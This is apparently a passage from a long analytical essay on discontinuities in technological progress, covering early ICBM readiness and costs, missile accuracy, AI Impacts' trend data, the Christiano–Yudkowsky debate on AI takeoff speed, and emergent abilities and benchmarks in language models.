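The result is very different if the crew fuels the missile beforehand. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an R-7 on maximum alert could launch in five to ten minutes, although crews could hold it at that point for only about an hour. A government planning a surprise attack could get nearly the full benefit of the missile's speed because it could choose when to launch, unlike a government responding to an attack. Even the attacker ran a risk, because reconnaissance aircraft could see the huge launch sites.

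American missiles used several fuels, so comparing the missiles shows when readiness improved. The table adds preparation time to a 25-minute flight, which is how long the Minuteman took in 1961 to fly almost exactly the distance from Moscow to New York.

| Missile | First on alert | Preparation | Order to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-7, normal readiness | December 1959 | 8 to 10 hours | 8.4 to 10.4 hours |
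| R-7, already fuelled | December 1959 | 5 to 10 minutes | 30 to 35 minutes |
| Atlas D | October 1959 | About 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Atlas F | 1962 | About 10 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Titan I | April 1962 | At least 15 minutes | At least 40 minutes |
| Minuteman | October 1962 | Less than 1 minute | Less than 26 minutes |
| Titan II | June 1963 | 1 to 2 minutes | 26 to 27 minutes |

The Atlas and Titan I also used liquid oxygen, but their crews could load it much faster. The Atlas D figure comes from *Convair B-65/SM-65/CGM-16/HGM-16 Atlas*. According to the National Park Service's *The Titan Missile*, the Titan II could launch in about a minute because its liquid propellant could stay in the tanks. A Park Service study, *U.S. Strategic Missile and Armament Systems (1950s–60s)*, gives the Titan II's launch time as two minutes. The Minuteman burned solid fuel, so it was always ready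 to fire.

The jump in speed, measured from order to arrival, came on 31 October 1959, when the United States put three Atlas missiles on alert in California. Its size depends on how long the missiles took to prepare for launch. If preparation took 15 minutes, the Atlas had an effective speed of about 6,075 knots and was just over 300 years ahead of the trend for aircraft. But the National Park Service also reports that crews needed up to two hours to fuel the first American ICBMs. If preparation took two hours, the Atlas was only about 63 years ahead, a moderate discontinuity.

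Saving another 15 minutes was a small gain compared with the 14 hours that an aircraft needed, but it mattered a great deal to American planners. They assumed that a war would begin with a Soviet attack on their missile and bomber bases. Time's *Ace in the Hole* explains that they wanted a missile they could fire within 15 minutes of the first radar warning. Any missile that took longer might be destroyed on the ground.

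The Titan I shows how much this deadline mattered. The United States had 54 of them, three to a site. The first missile at each site needed at least 15 minutes, and the other two followed at intervals of seven and a half. Even if the order came the moment the radar showed an attack, at most 18 of the 54 could leave in time:

54 missiles ÷ 3 per site = 18 missiles within 15 minutes

Every working Minuteman could be launched within 15 minutes. For a government that expected to be attacked first, the number of missiles it could launch in that time was a better measure than flight time, and on that measure the Minuteman was a much bigger advance than the Atlas or Titan I.

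### Numbers and cost

The first R-7s could have destroyed a few cities but not an enemy's forces. The Soviet defence ministry proposed about fifty launch pads, but Siddiqi reports that the enormous cost ended that plan and that the Soviet Union built only four, one of them for space launches. Each missile carried a warhead with the power of several million tons of TNT, so even a handful might have deterred an attack.

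The United States built far more. It had 132 Atlas launchers and 54 Titan I launchers by the end of 1962, according to a U.S. Space Force history. The force had started with three missiles 38 months earlier, so it had doubled about every six months. By the end of 1967, it also had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Because the series starts from zero, we can't express the jump as years of earlier progress, but the figures show that most of the growth in striking power came years after the jump in speed.

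Costs are harder to compare. *SM-65 Atlas Inter-Continental Ballistic Missile System 1956-1965*, a page on an enthusiasts' website, puts the Atlas programme at more than $4.3 billion in 1960 dollars:

$4.3 billion ÷ 132 launchers ≈ $33 million per launcher

This includes development. The cost per warhead delivered would have been higher because some missiles would have failed. If half had failed, it would have been about $65 million. The launchers also had short lives. According to the history page of Air Force Global Strike Command, the Air Force judged the Atlas to be of limited use almost as soon as it was deployed, mainly because of its liquid fuel, and the missile was out of service by 1965.

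The Minuteman was probably much cheaper. Congress provided $140 million for it in 1958 and added $2 billion a year later, to be spent over five years. That comes to about $2.1 million for each of the 1,000 missiles. The full cost must have been higher because spending continued, but it would need to be about fifteen times as high to match the Atlas's cost per missile. Most of the improvement in cost therefore seems to have come with the second generation of missiles, as it did with jet airliners.

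### The Paris Gun and the V-2

Earlier long-range weapons had also set records without changing a war. In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 120 kilometres away with an enormous cannon, the Paris Gun. AI Impacts puts the gun 227 years ahead of the trend in the highest altitude reached by a man-made object. The V-2, a German ballistic missile, was another 120 years ahead in 1942. Grace includes the Paris Gun among the ten events that caused large and robust jumps, but not the V-2, perhaps because the trend was unclear after the gun's leap.

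Neither weapon's designers were trying to reach a great height. Altitude was a by-product of range, as the formula for a projectile fired at 45 degrees shows:

Greatest height = range ÷ 4

A V-2 with a range of 320 kilometres had to climb to a height of about 80 kilometres. The same formula gives a height of 30 kilometres for the Paris Gun's shells, but they rose to around 40 because the gunners aimed more steeply to get them quickly into thin air, where there was less drag. Hardly anyone was therefore trying to improve altitude in 1918.

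The shelling killed about 250 people in Paris and had little military effect. The V-2 did more harm but was still a poor substitute for a bomber. Germany fired roughly 3,000 of them, each carrying about a ton of explosive. Their combined payload was less than that of two American raids the size of the one on Tokyo in March 1945, and about a thousandth of the tonnage the Allies dropped on Europe. The missiles killed several thousand people, or perhaps one to three per missile, while the average raid on a Japanese city killed 11 people per bomber.

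A bomber can also fly again. In the ten days after the Tokyo raid began, the Americans lost one B-29 for every 72 flights, and a B-29 carried about six tons:

72 flights × 6 tons ≈ 430 tons of bombs per aircraft lost

Germany would have needed more than 400 V-2s to deliver the weight of bombs that bombers over Japan delivered for each aircraft lost. This comparison leaves out crews, fuel and airfields, and Japan's defences were weak by then. Missiles are worth more to a country whose bombers can't get through. German bombers over Britain faced much stronger defences than Japan's, while nobody could shoot down a V-2.

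For years after the war, American air force leaders saw missiles as a supplement to bombers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* gives two good reasons. The first atomic bombs weighed five tons, too much for any missile then in prospect. They were also effective only within about half a mile, and missiles were too inaccurate to land that close. Thermonuclear bombs, which get much of their energy from fusing atoms, were lighter and far more powerful, and they removed both obstacles in the 1950s. Missile designers also needed stronger engines and a nose cone that could survive the heat of re-entry. The jump in 1957 thus depended on several technologies each reaching the level a long-range missile needed.

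### Accuracy

AI Impacts believes that later ICBMs have not been much faster than the first ones may have been, and it knows of no faster missile. Judged by speed, long-range weapons therefore appear to have made little progress since the 1950s. But they have become much more accurate, which makes an enormous difference against small, hardened targets such as missile silos.

The usual measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. For a weapon that destroys the target from any distance up to L, the chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly:

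Chance of success = 1 − 0.5^((L ÷ CEP)²)

Western estimates put the R-7's CEP at about 3,700 metres. Suppose that its warhead could destroy a silo from 1,000 metres away. Its chance of success would be only about 5 percent. Reducing the CEP to 500 metres would raise the chance to 94 percent. To get the same result with a bigger warhead, designers would need to increase L by a factor of 7.4. Since the reach of a blast grows with the cube root of its energy, this would take about 400 times the energy:

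7.4³ ≈ 405

The formula depends only on the ratio of L to CEP, so a weapon with a much smaller explosion can have the same chance of destroying the silo if it is accurate enough. A weapon that must explode within 10 metres of the silo to destroy it also has a 94 percent chance of doing so if its CEP is 5 metres.

Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, investigated whether conventional weapons can now disable missile silos. He compared the ground motion from a nuclear explosion at the surface with that from a conventional explosion below it, then calculated how close the conventional weapon would have to land. He found that precise American cruise missiles would typically have well over a 90 percent chance of disabling a silo, about the same as American nuclear ballistic missiles. But cruise missiles are far slower. Even the BrahMos,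 which AI Impacts describes as reportedly the fastest supersonic cruise missile, flies at less than a fifth of the speed of an ICBM.

In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fast conventional missiles, provided they are as accurate as their designers intend. Both studies are calculations about weapons that nobody has fired at a working silo in war.

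Speed still matters if the target can leave. A cruise missile flying at 500 knots takes two hours to travel 1,000 nautical miles. If the defenders see it coming, they can launch a Minuteman in less than a minute, and the cruise missile will hit an empty silo. Snyder's percentages apply only if the Minuteman is still in its silo. For a target that can't move, such as a bridge or a factory, accuracy is usually a more useful measure than speed.

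### Missiles that fell short of expectations

Russia's war in Ukraine has been a rare test of new long-range weapons. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* compares what officials and analysts expected of four Russian weapons with how they performed. Two of them, the Kinzhal and the Tsirkon, are "hypersonic" missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Ballistic missiles with ranges of more than a few hundred kilometres have always flown that fast. The newer missiles differ mainly in using lift from the air to stay up and manoeuvre.

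Many Western observers expected these missiles to transform warfare, and some thought no defence could stop them. Russia first used the Kinzhal in March 2022, against supply depots that ordinary missiles could also have hit. In May 2023 Ukrainian crews shot one down with an American Patriot system, using a type of interceptor from the late 1990s. They have since stopped about a quarter of the Kinzhals they tried to intercept. By the end of 2024 Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons fired, although analysts had expected the Tsirkon to be harder to stop than the Kinzhal.

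The third weapon, the Oreshnik, is a ballistic missile with a range of a few thousand kilometres. Russia fired one at a factory in the city of Dnipro in November 2024. The strike caused alarm at first, but the damage was reportedly limited, and one analyst called it an incredibly expensive way to do so little. The fourth weapon is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a glide bomb, a type of weapon first used in the Second World War. Most analysts had paid the kit little attention, and it did better than they expected.

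Tracy concludes that forecasters should start by asking how a new weapon would perform in the kind of war people already fight. Fox similarly warns in the *RUSI Journal* against strategies that assume the best case for precision weapons. Tracy's evidence supports this advice, but it covers only four weapons in one war, and it compares performance with expectations instead of an earlier trend. A missile can fall short of expectations and still improve on earlier missiles. About three-quarters of the Kinzhals that Ukraine tried to intercept got through, but judging whether that was ahead of trend would require a series of interception rates for earlier missiles facing similar defences.

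### Deadlier weapons, lower casualty rates

Defenders can also reduce a weapon's effect by changing how they fight. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, created an index of how deadly weapons are, based on factors including rate of fire, range, accuracy, reliability and the number of people one strike could hit. He found that weapons became far deadlier over the centuries, while the share of an army killed or wounded in a day of battle fell. He attributed the fall mainly to armies spreading out.

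Some arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that a new shell is deadly over ten times the area of an old one, but each soldier now has twenty times as much ground to himself. A shell that lands at random among the troops will hit half as many people as before:

10 ÷ 20 = 0.5

A measure of the shell's performance would show a tenfold gain, while casualties per shell would fall by half.

Both sides of Dupuy's comparison have weaknesses. Many of the factors in the index call for judgement, and because it multiplies them, small errors add up. If six factors are each 20 percent too high, the result is three times too high. Daily casualty rates are also misleading when battles differ in length. An army that loses 15 percent of its soldiers in a one-day battle has a much higher daily rate than one that loses 1 percent a day for a month, but the second army loses more in total:

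1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

A low casualty rate doesn't prove that a weapon had little effect. Soldiers who have to scatter and dig in are harder to kill, but they also find it harder to attack together, which casualty figures don't measure.

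## Are the measures people care about smoother?

In January 2015, Grace guessed that progress is more continuous on measures closer to what people want. She had just noted that the atomic bomb jumped seven thousand years' worth of progress in energy per kilogram but showed no clear gain in energy per dollar. She thought destruction per dollar would be closer still to what governments wanted, the chance of winning the war closer than that, and the national interest as a whole closest. If she is right, people who follow a technology's cost and usefulness will seldom be surprised, even when its individual features jump.

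### What the investigation counted

By April 2020, AI Impacts had examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. It found at least one discontinuity in 20 of the trends and a large one in 15. It counted 88 discontinuities in total, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Since one event can break several records, just 63 events produced all 88. Ten of them produced large, robust jumps, and Grace lists another five with moderate, robust ones. The remaining 48 events departed from trends too noisy or sparse for the departure to be remarkable.

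The jumps were very unevenly distributed:

| | Product features | Technical features | Product performance | All other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 16 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Trends with a discontinuity | 13 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Discontinuities per trend | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Trends with a large discontinuity | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Large discontinuities per trend | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last column includes the three value measures, none of which had a discontinuity. The one affected trend in that column appears to be book production, because the numbers match. Grace doesn't consider any of the book production jumps robust, and no performance measure had a large jump, so all ten large, robust events must have been jumps in features.

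### How strong is the pattern?

An exact test shows how easily chance could produce the difference between product features and performance measures. Of these 22 trends, 15 had a discontinuity and 7 did not. If the kind of measure made no difference, the six performance measures would be like a random draw from the 22. The chance that such a draw includes at most two of the 15 is:

(7 + 315 + 3,675) ÷ 74,613 ≈ 0.054

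The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to draw six trends of which none, one or two had a discontinuity, and 74,613 is the number of ways to draw any six. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in nineteen. That is close to the usual threshold of one in twenty, but the result depends a good deal on how the trends are sorted.

| Comparison | Features with a jump | Performance measures with a jump | Probability by chance |
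|---|---|---|---|
| Any jump, product features only | 13 of 16 | 2 of 6 | 5% |
| Any jump, technical features included | 17 of 24 | 2 of 6 | 11% |
| Any jump, one entry per subject for product features | 5 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 30% |
| Any jump, Atlantic speeds counted as performance | 10 of 13 | 5 of 9 | 28% |
| Large jump, product features only | 11 of 16 | 0 of 6 | 0.6% |
| Large jump, early cotton gins included | 11 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 4% |
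| Large jump, Atlantic speeds counted as performance | 8 of 13 | 3 of 9 | 19% |

The row with one entry per subject is there because the test assumes that the trends are independent, which they aren't. Judging by the case studies, the 13 affected product features cover only five subjects: tall structures, ship size, Atlantic crossings, bridge spans and altitude. Four of the 13 are height records for structures, and a single building can break several of those at once. (The row assumes that the three unaffected product features are three more subjects.)

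The Atlantic records raise a different problem, which is whether speed counts as a feature or as performance. AI Impacts must have counted the speeds of passengers, messages and weapons as features, since its performance measures have no large jumps. But a fast crossing was a large part of what people wanted from an ocean liner, and a government recalling a regiment wanted a short message to arrive quickly. Counting these speeds as performance measures would remove most of the evidence for the pattern.

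The absence of large jumps in performance also depends on how AI Impacts treats bad data. Cotton cleaned per person per day is one of its performance measures, and two gins from before Whitney's appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend. Grace explains that the researchers did not count jumps when the data were too poor to be confident in them, and gives these gins as an example. The rule is sensible, but it removes jumps from whichever kind of measure has the worst records.

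Value measures have the worst records of all. In the whole collection, 18 of the 38 trends had no discontinuity, so the chance that three trends picked at random would all be smooth is:

(18 ÷ 38)³ ≈ 11 percent

However, product features raise the overall rate of discontinuities. Of the other 22 trends, 15 had no discontinuity, and at that rate three trends in a row would all be smooth about one time in three. For two of the three value measures, the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, the evidence was too weak for a clear verdict. AI Impacts recorded no discontinuity for either, but that doesn't show that progress was smooth.

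Selection could also have created the pattern, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Grace points out that outsiders may spot jumps more easily in some kinds of measure than in others. A graph of ship sizes shows an obvious leap, while hardly anyone has seen a graph of the cost of treating syphilis. If people suggested ships because of the graph and penicillin because it was famous, features like ship size would show more jumps in the collection than value measures, even if both jumped equally often in general.

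Grace changed her mind about how common jumps are. Good examples had been hard to find, which she took as a sign that there were few, but her team later came across many in places where they weren't particularly looking. Her guess about the measures people care about could still be right, but these counts support it only modestly.

### Comparing measures of the same technology

A fairer test compares several measures of one technology, because the invention and its date stay the same. The atomic bomb supports Grace's guess when energy is compared with cost. The cotton gin also supports it, since it was a moderate discontinuity in pounds per person but did not change the trend in national output. The R-7 missile was about 500 years ahead of trend in speed across the Atlantic, but at normal readiness it was behind trend in the time from order to arrival.

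For penicillin, by contrast, the measure closer to what doctors wanted may be the less smooth one. The share of all patients cured may have jumped, while the share cured among those who finished treatment did not. A measure can be smooth because it omits what improved, and the second measure omits any increase in the share of patients who finished treatment.

The bomb is also a complicated case. Area destroyed per bomber is closer than energy per dollar to what a general cares about, and it probably did jump. Grace suspected this when she made her guess. If measures became steadily smoother the closer they were to what people want, energy per dollar should have jumped more than area destroyed per bomber.

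### Effort uses up the easy gains

Grace suggests that people had already found many small ways to make explosives cheaper. The same could be true of anything people care about enough to search hard for improvements. Suppose a measure doubles in ten years. If one project produces the whole gain, the measure stays flat and then jumps by ten years' worth of progress. If a hundred equal improvements produce it, each adds about 0.7 percent, or five weeks of progress.

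This explanation works only if small improvements are possible, and there were none between chemical and nuclear energy. Grace concedes that people also cared quite a bit about explosive power per weight, which mattered because aircraft had to carry the bombs, so the lack of intermediate materials explains the jump better than a lack of interest does.

Effort can also go into the wrong approach. Many people wanted warmer superconductors, but most of them had been looking at the wrong materials. Physicists had searched since 1911, and they thought a successful theory from 1957 ruled out temperatures above about 30 kelvin. The researchers who made the breakthrough in 1986 had switched from metal alloys to ceramics three years earlier, and a better ceramic produced the 140-year jump in 1987.

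People can want a product without paying for much research to improve it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point about printing. He estimates that Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when the press arrived, which took perhaps 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably only a tiny part of that labour went into finding better ways to copy books. If copying did become abruptly cheaper, then people cared a great deal about the thing that jumped but had hardly tried to improve it. The explanation therefore predicts smooth progress only where people do a lot of research, which is a narrower claim than Grace's guess that progress is smoother in whatever people want.

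Nobody seems to have tested even this narrower claim properly. Grace lists it among the questions her data might help answer, asking whether trends jump less when people put more effort more directly into improving them.

### People start projects as soon as they pay

The idea that people start projects as soon as they become slightly worthwhile also predicts smooth progress in cost-effectiveness. A simple calculation shows how quickly people would have to act. Suppose that the old technology becomes 2 percent more cost-effective each year and the new one 6 percent, and that they are equal today. If everyone ignores the new technology for D years, it will have gained 6D percent (in logarithms) by the time someone uses it, and the old trend would have needed 3D years to gain as much:

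Jump = 6D ÷ 2 − D = 2D years

Five years of neglect is therefore enough for a moderate discontinuity. If people notice within a year, the jump is only two years. A new technology that improves much faster than the old one leaves even less time, as aircraft did when they overtook ships on the Atlantic.

Paul Christiano, whose estimates of the bomb's strategic effect appear above, thinks that people usually do notice in time. In his view, a new technology normally starts out worse than the old one and improves until it overtakes it. In a small field, hardly anyone may pay attention before that happens, but in a large one, investors have usually been spending heavily for years. He expects most apparent exceptions in large fields to come from private projects that keep their early results secret, so that outsiders see a jump when the results are announced, while insiders have seen steady improvement.

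The Manhattan Project was secret, but this explanation still doesn't fit the bomb, because nobody had been waiting for a bomb to become affordable. Grace adds that once people took the idea seriously, they thought it deserved a significant share of national output. That would be an odd judgement about a project that had only just become worthwhile.

### Small improvements average out

A broad measure can be smooth because it combines many parts that jump at different times. Suppose that one part of a product becomes ten times cheaper overnight, and that the cost of the part and of the whole product had each been falling by 3 percent a year. For the part alone, this is a jump of 76 years. The effect on the whole product depends on the part's share of the cost:

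| Part's share of total cost | Fall in total cost | Progress in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.5 percent | 1.5 years |
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 6.5 years |
| 60 percent | 54 percent | 25 years |

Averaging smooths a measure only if no single part dominates it. Enriching uranium took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, so a sudden improvement in enrichment could have produced a moderate discontinuity in the total cost. The bomb's cost per unit of energy was close to that of TNT, but not because hundreds of independent surprises cancelled out.

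The trends in Grace's collection do not support her intuition that measures with more parts should be smoother. By that reasoning, the energy stored in a fuel might jump more than the power of an engine, which might jump more than the speed of a car. But the eight trends that concern basic physics were not especially jumpy, and product features, which often depend on many parts, had more than four times as many discontinuities per trend. This is evidence against averaging across parts as a general explanation for smoothness, although the same selection problems apply.

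Averaging also creates a problem for gradualists. If a measure such as national income is smooth because it combines thousands of things, it may stay smooth while something very important within it changes.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, Christiano debated these questions with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI could kill everyone. The debate was about how abruptly AI will transform the world, but much of it concerned the history of technology. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary, describes Christiano as the successor to Robin Hanson, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. Christiano thought gradual change more likely, but still saw about a one in three chance of a fast transformation.

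#### The case for gradual progress

Christiano claims that making a technology valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that more people do that work when the possible rewards are greater. Together these claims imply that progress in large fields will mostly be gradual by most measures. Big jumps happen, but he thinks they make up a very small share of all technological progress.

Grace's figures offer a rough check on the claim that most progress is gradual. On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, or 38 percent in trends that had at least one. People suspected the trends in this sample of having discontinuities, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. The figures fit the claim, but 14 percent is not negligible, and the average doesn't show how much money was going into each field.

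The Wright brothers' first plane is Christiano's example of an invention that appeared suddenly but didn't matter much at first. It had to become far better before it could carry passengers or goods, and by then aviation was turning into an industry. He thinks few people worked on flight before 1903 partly because a plane that barely flew was worth so little. Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the discussion, explained that on this view, progress should be smooth on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, rather than on the height a machine can fly when almost nobody is trying to fly.

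Shah defends the use of historical frequencies. If one technology in twenty has had some dramatic effect, he would start with a 5 percent chance that the next one will, then change that number as he learns how the technology works. Learning that the bomb relied on entirely new physics would have been a good reason to raise the estimate.

Another participant in the online discussion tried to find such a frequency by judging the histories of 50 technologies, from ceramics to wind power. Twelve of them, or 24 percent, seemed to include a big discontinuity. Shah thought this reasonable for a jump at some point in a technology's whole history, but said that a jump at one particular moment is much less likely. If a history has five stages, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one is:

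1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent

He also questioned several of the twelve because of how they were measured. The use of petroleum took off in the 1850s, for instance, but any better product that replaces a worse one can show a jump in use. He would rather know whether people suddenly became better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. Another entry was the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips. A reader replied that when the MOSFET was invented in 1959, the number of computations a dollar could buy kept improving at almost the same pace.

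#### The case against relying on smooth measures

Yudkowsky accepts that smooth curves exist but objects that people choose them afterwards, so the curves would not have helped anyone foresee the change at the time. He thinks a historian can always fit the Wright brothers into a story of steady progress in travel, but someone reasoning this way in 1900 could not have predicted their flight. He adds that even the atomic bomb could look ordinary if measured industry-wide, by destruction per dollar of total spending.

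A smooth measure of inputs can also hide an abrupt change in results. Yudkowsky's example is the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Raising it from 0.999 to 1.001 is a change of 0.2 percent. But over 10,000 generations, which can pass very quickly, the number of fissions per generation changes by very different amounts:

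0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

The chain reaction nearly dies out in one case and grows 22,000-fold in the other. Someone who wants energy from the reactor cares about the fissions, so here the measure closer to the purpose changes more abruptly. If important technologies often have such thresholds, Grace's guess could be wrong for the cases that matter most.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates the same worry with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year. When its intelligence score goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a slight improvement on some test. When the score goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though intelligence grew at the same rate in both years.

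Christiano asked for examples of such abrupt impact other than nuclear weapons, which he considers close to the limit of what is plausible. Yudkowsky's main example was biological. Humans have much in common with chimpanzees, but only humans build power stations and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could improve abruptly once evolution began to favour it. The summary compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. Its sales would jump when it hired one, but most companies already have one. The summary treats this reply as convincing enough to give the comparison with chimpanzees little weight. The reply supports the idea that neglected measures jump, but it doesn't show that heavily funded ones can't.

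Rob Bensinger, an ally of Yudkowsky's in the discussion, objected to using the history of other inventions at all. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that future bombs will destroy cities using unknown physics. To estimate how powerful those bombs could be, they would need to study the physics, and records of ships and buildings would hardly help. Shah agreed that new physics makes historical comparisons much less useful, but he and Bensinger disagreed about how often a new technology should be treated that way.

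#### A dispute about Go

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to know the size of the jump in computer Go, but they had difficulty agreeing even on a measure. Christiano first used "stones", the handicaps that weaker players receive, and estimated that programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. By that measure, DeepMind's programs were about five or six years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the unit afterwards to make the progress look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before the breakthrough.

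He then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a standard rating scale for players. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points above the leading program of five years earlier, and the old rate had been about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years

Christiano subtracted at least two years to account for more computing power, and thought the ratings exaggerated the gap between the strongest programs. His best guess was still about ten years, the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He did not see this as a serious problem for his view, because little money had gone into Go before a large laboratory took it up. The case fits his claim about spending, but it also shows that a careful gradualist, using a graph made in advance, could get a jump twice as large by changing the unit.

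### What evidence would separate the views?

A random sample of trends would help most with Grace's guess. Researchers would have to choose the technologies without looking at their graphs and name a feature, a performance measure and a value measure for each. Suppose that half of all features jump at some point but only a quarter of value measures do. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent standard, researchers would need roughly this many trends of each kind:

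7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.25² ≈ 55

AI Impacts had three value measures. Using several measures of the same technologies could reduce the number needed, but only if the cost data were good enough to reveal a jump.

Testing Christiano's explanation would also require figures for research spending. If he is right, jumps should become smaller and rarer as more money goes into improving a measure, even among measures that people value equally. Frequent large jumps in well-funded fields would therefore count heavily against his explanation, while another large jump in something almost nobody was working on would not.

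Yudkowsky's claim about hindsight needs a different test, because a measure can be smooth without giving any warning. For each past surprise, researchers could check which trends people were tracking beforehand and what those trends implied. Nobody in 1940 could have predicted from the price of TNT that a single aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city. By contrast, Grace argues that people who watched rockets getting faster could have predicted the sudden jump in how fast weapons could cross the Atlantic. In that case, the useful warning came from a feature measure, and the smoother trend in aircraft speed was misleading.

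Forecasts made in advance would be better still, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Both expected most measurable trends to continue in most years. Suppose that one forecaster gives a trend a 1 percent chance of jumping each year and another gives it 5 percent. After twenty years without a jump, the evidence favours the first forecaster by little more than two to one:

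0.99²⁰ ÷ 0.95²⁰ ≈ 2.3

Following a hundred independent trends for just one year would tell them much more:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ÷ 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 62

If so many trends went a year without a jump, that would be strong evidence that jumps are rare in technologies of that kind. It would do less to settle the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because they also disagree about whether the technology they were debating is of that kind.

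## Applying the choice to progress in AI

The early history of AI looks smooth by the ten-year standard. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in image recognition when the program AlexNet appeared in 2012, or in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018.

The ten-year standard is of little use for recent AI systems. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. To be ten years ahead of that trend, a model would have to beat the forecast by about 140 points. The best score rose by only about 47 points from OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to the leading model of November 2026. For AI, it makes more sense to measure leads in months and check whether they are larger than the usual scatter around the trend.

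### Scoring rules and sudden abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so its most basic feature measure is its prediction error, which falls smoothly as models get larger. Some abilities, however, seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

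In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point: all-or-nothing scores such as "exact match" can rise sharply while the probabilities underneath improve smoothly. Suppose that a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right:

80 percent accuracy per step: 0.80²⁰ ≈ 1 percent of tasks

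95 percent accuracy per step: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent of tasks

Accuracy per step has risen by less than a fifth, while success on the whole task has risen about thirtyfold. The effect on years of progress is just as large. Suppose that accuracy per step rose from 80 percent to 83 percent in one year and to 86 percent in the next, and that a new model reaches 95 percent a year later.

| Measure | Past rate | New gain | Jump |
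|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step, linear trend | 3 points per year | 9 points | 2 years |
| Success on 20 steps, linear trend | 1.9 points per year | 31 points | 15.5 years |
| Success on 20 steps, exponential trend | Doubles each year | 7.3 times | 1.8 years |

The model counts as a moderate discontinuity only against the linear trend in whole-task success. The exponential trend removes the effect, just as it gives the same jump for a length and for its cube. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that a curve like this can also look like a sudden step if researchers have tested only a few models along it.

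Later work has challenged the argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that some smooth scores reward the wrong thing. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, so lower is better. Take multiple-choice questions with four options, where each option is correct equally often. A model that is always certain of option A has an error of 0 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, while a model that gives every option 25 percent always has the same error:

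Always certain of A: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 2 = 1.5

25 percent for each option: 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The second model's score is twice as good, yet neither score reflects any knowledge about the questions. The paper also found that some abilities still appeared suddenly on continuous scores once prediction error had fallen to a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the paper's description of this level as a "tipping point". A similarly titled survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also argues that changing the score does not make the jumps vanish. Its counterexamples include modular arithmetic and converting words into phonetic symbols.

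The 2023 argument explains some sudden abilities but probably not all of them. Even where it applies, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one. A customer who needs a working program gets little from 19 correct steps out of 20, so success on the whole task matters more, and the sharp rise is real for that customer. Accuracy per step is more useful to a forecaster because it gives earlier warning. The dispute is also about model size rather than dates, so an ability that appears abruptly as models grow is a jump when measured in years only if developers move past that size faster than the trend implied.

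### One benchmark or many

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently AI agents learn to handle unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

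That is a very large gain for eight months, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The series starts close to zero and will soon end, because scores can't go above 100 percent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this as usual for benchmarks, since models master each one too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend through it. The order of the models also reverses with software adapted to each developer's models, with which Astra scored 100 percent and Fable 97.7 percent.

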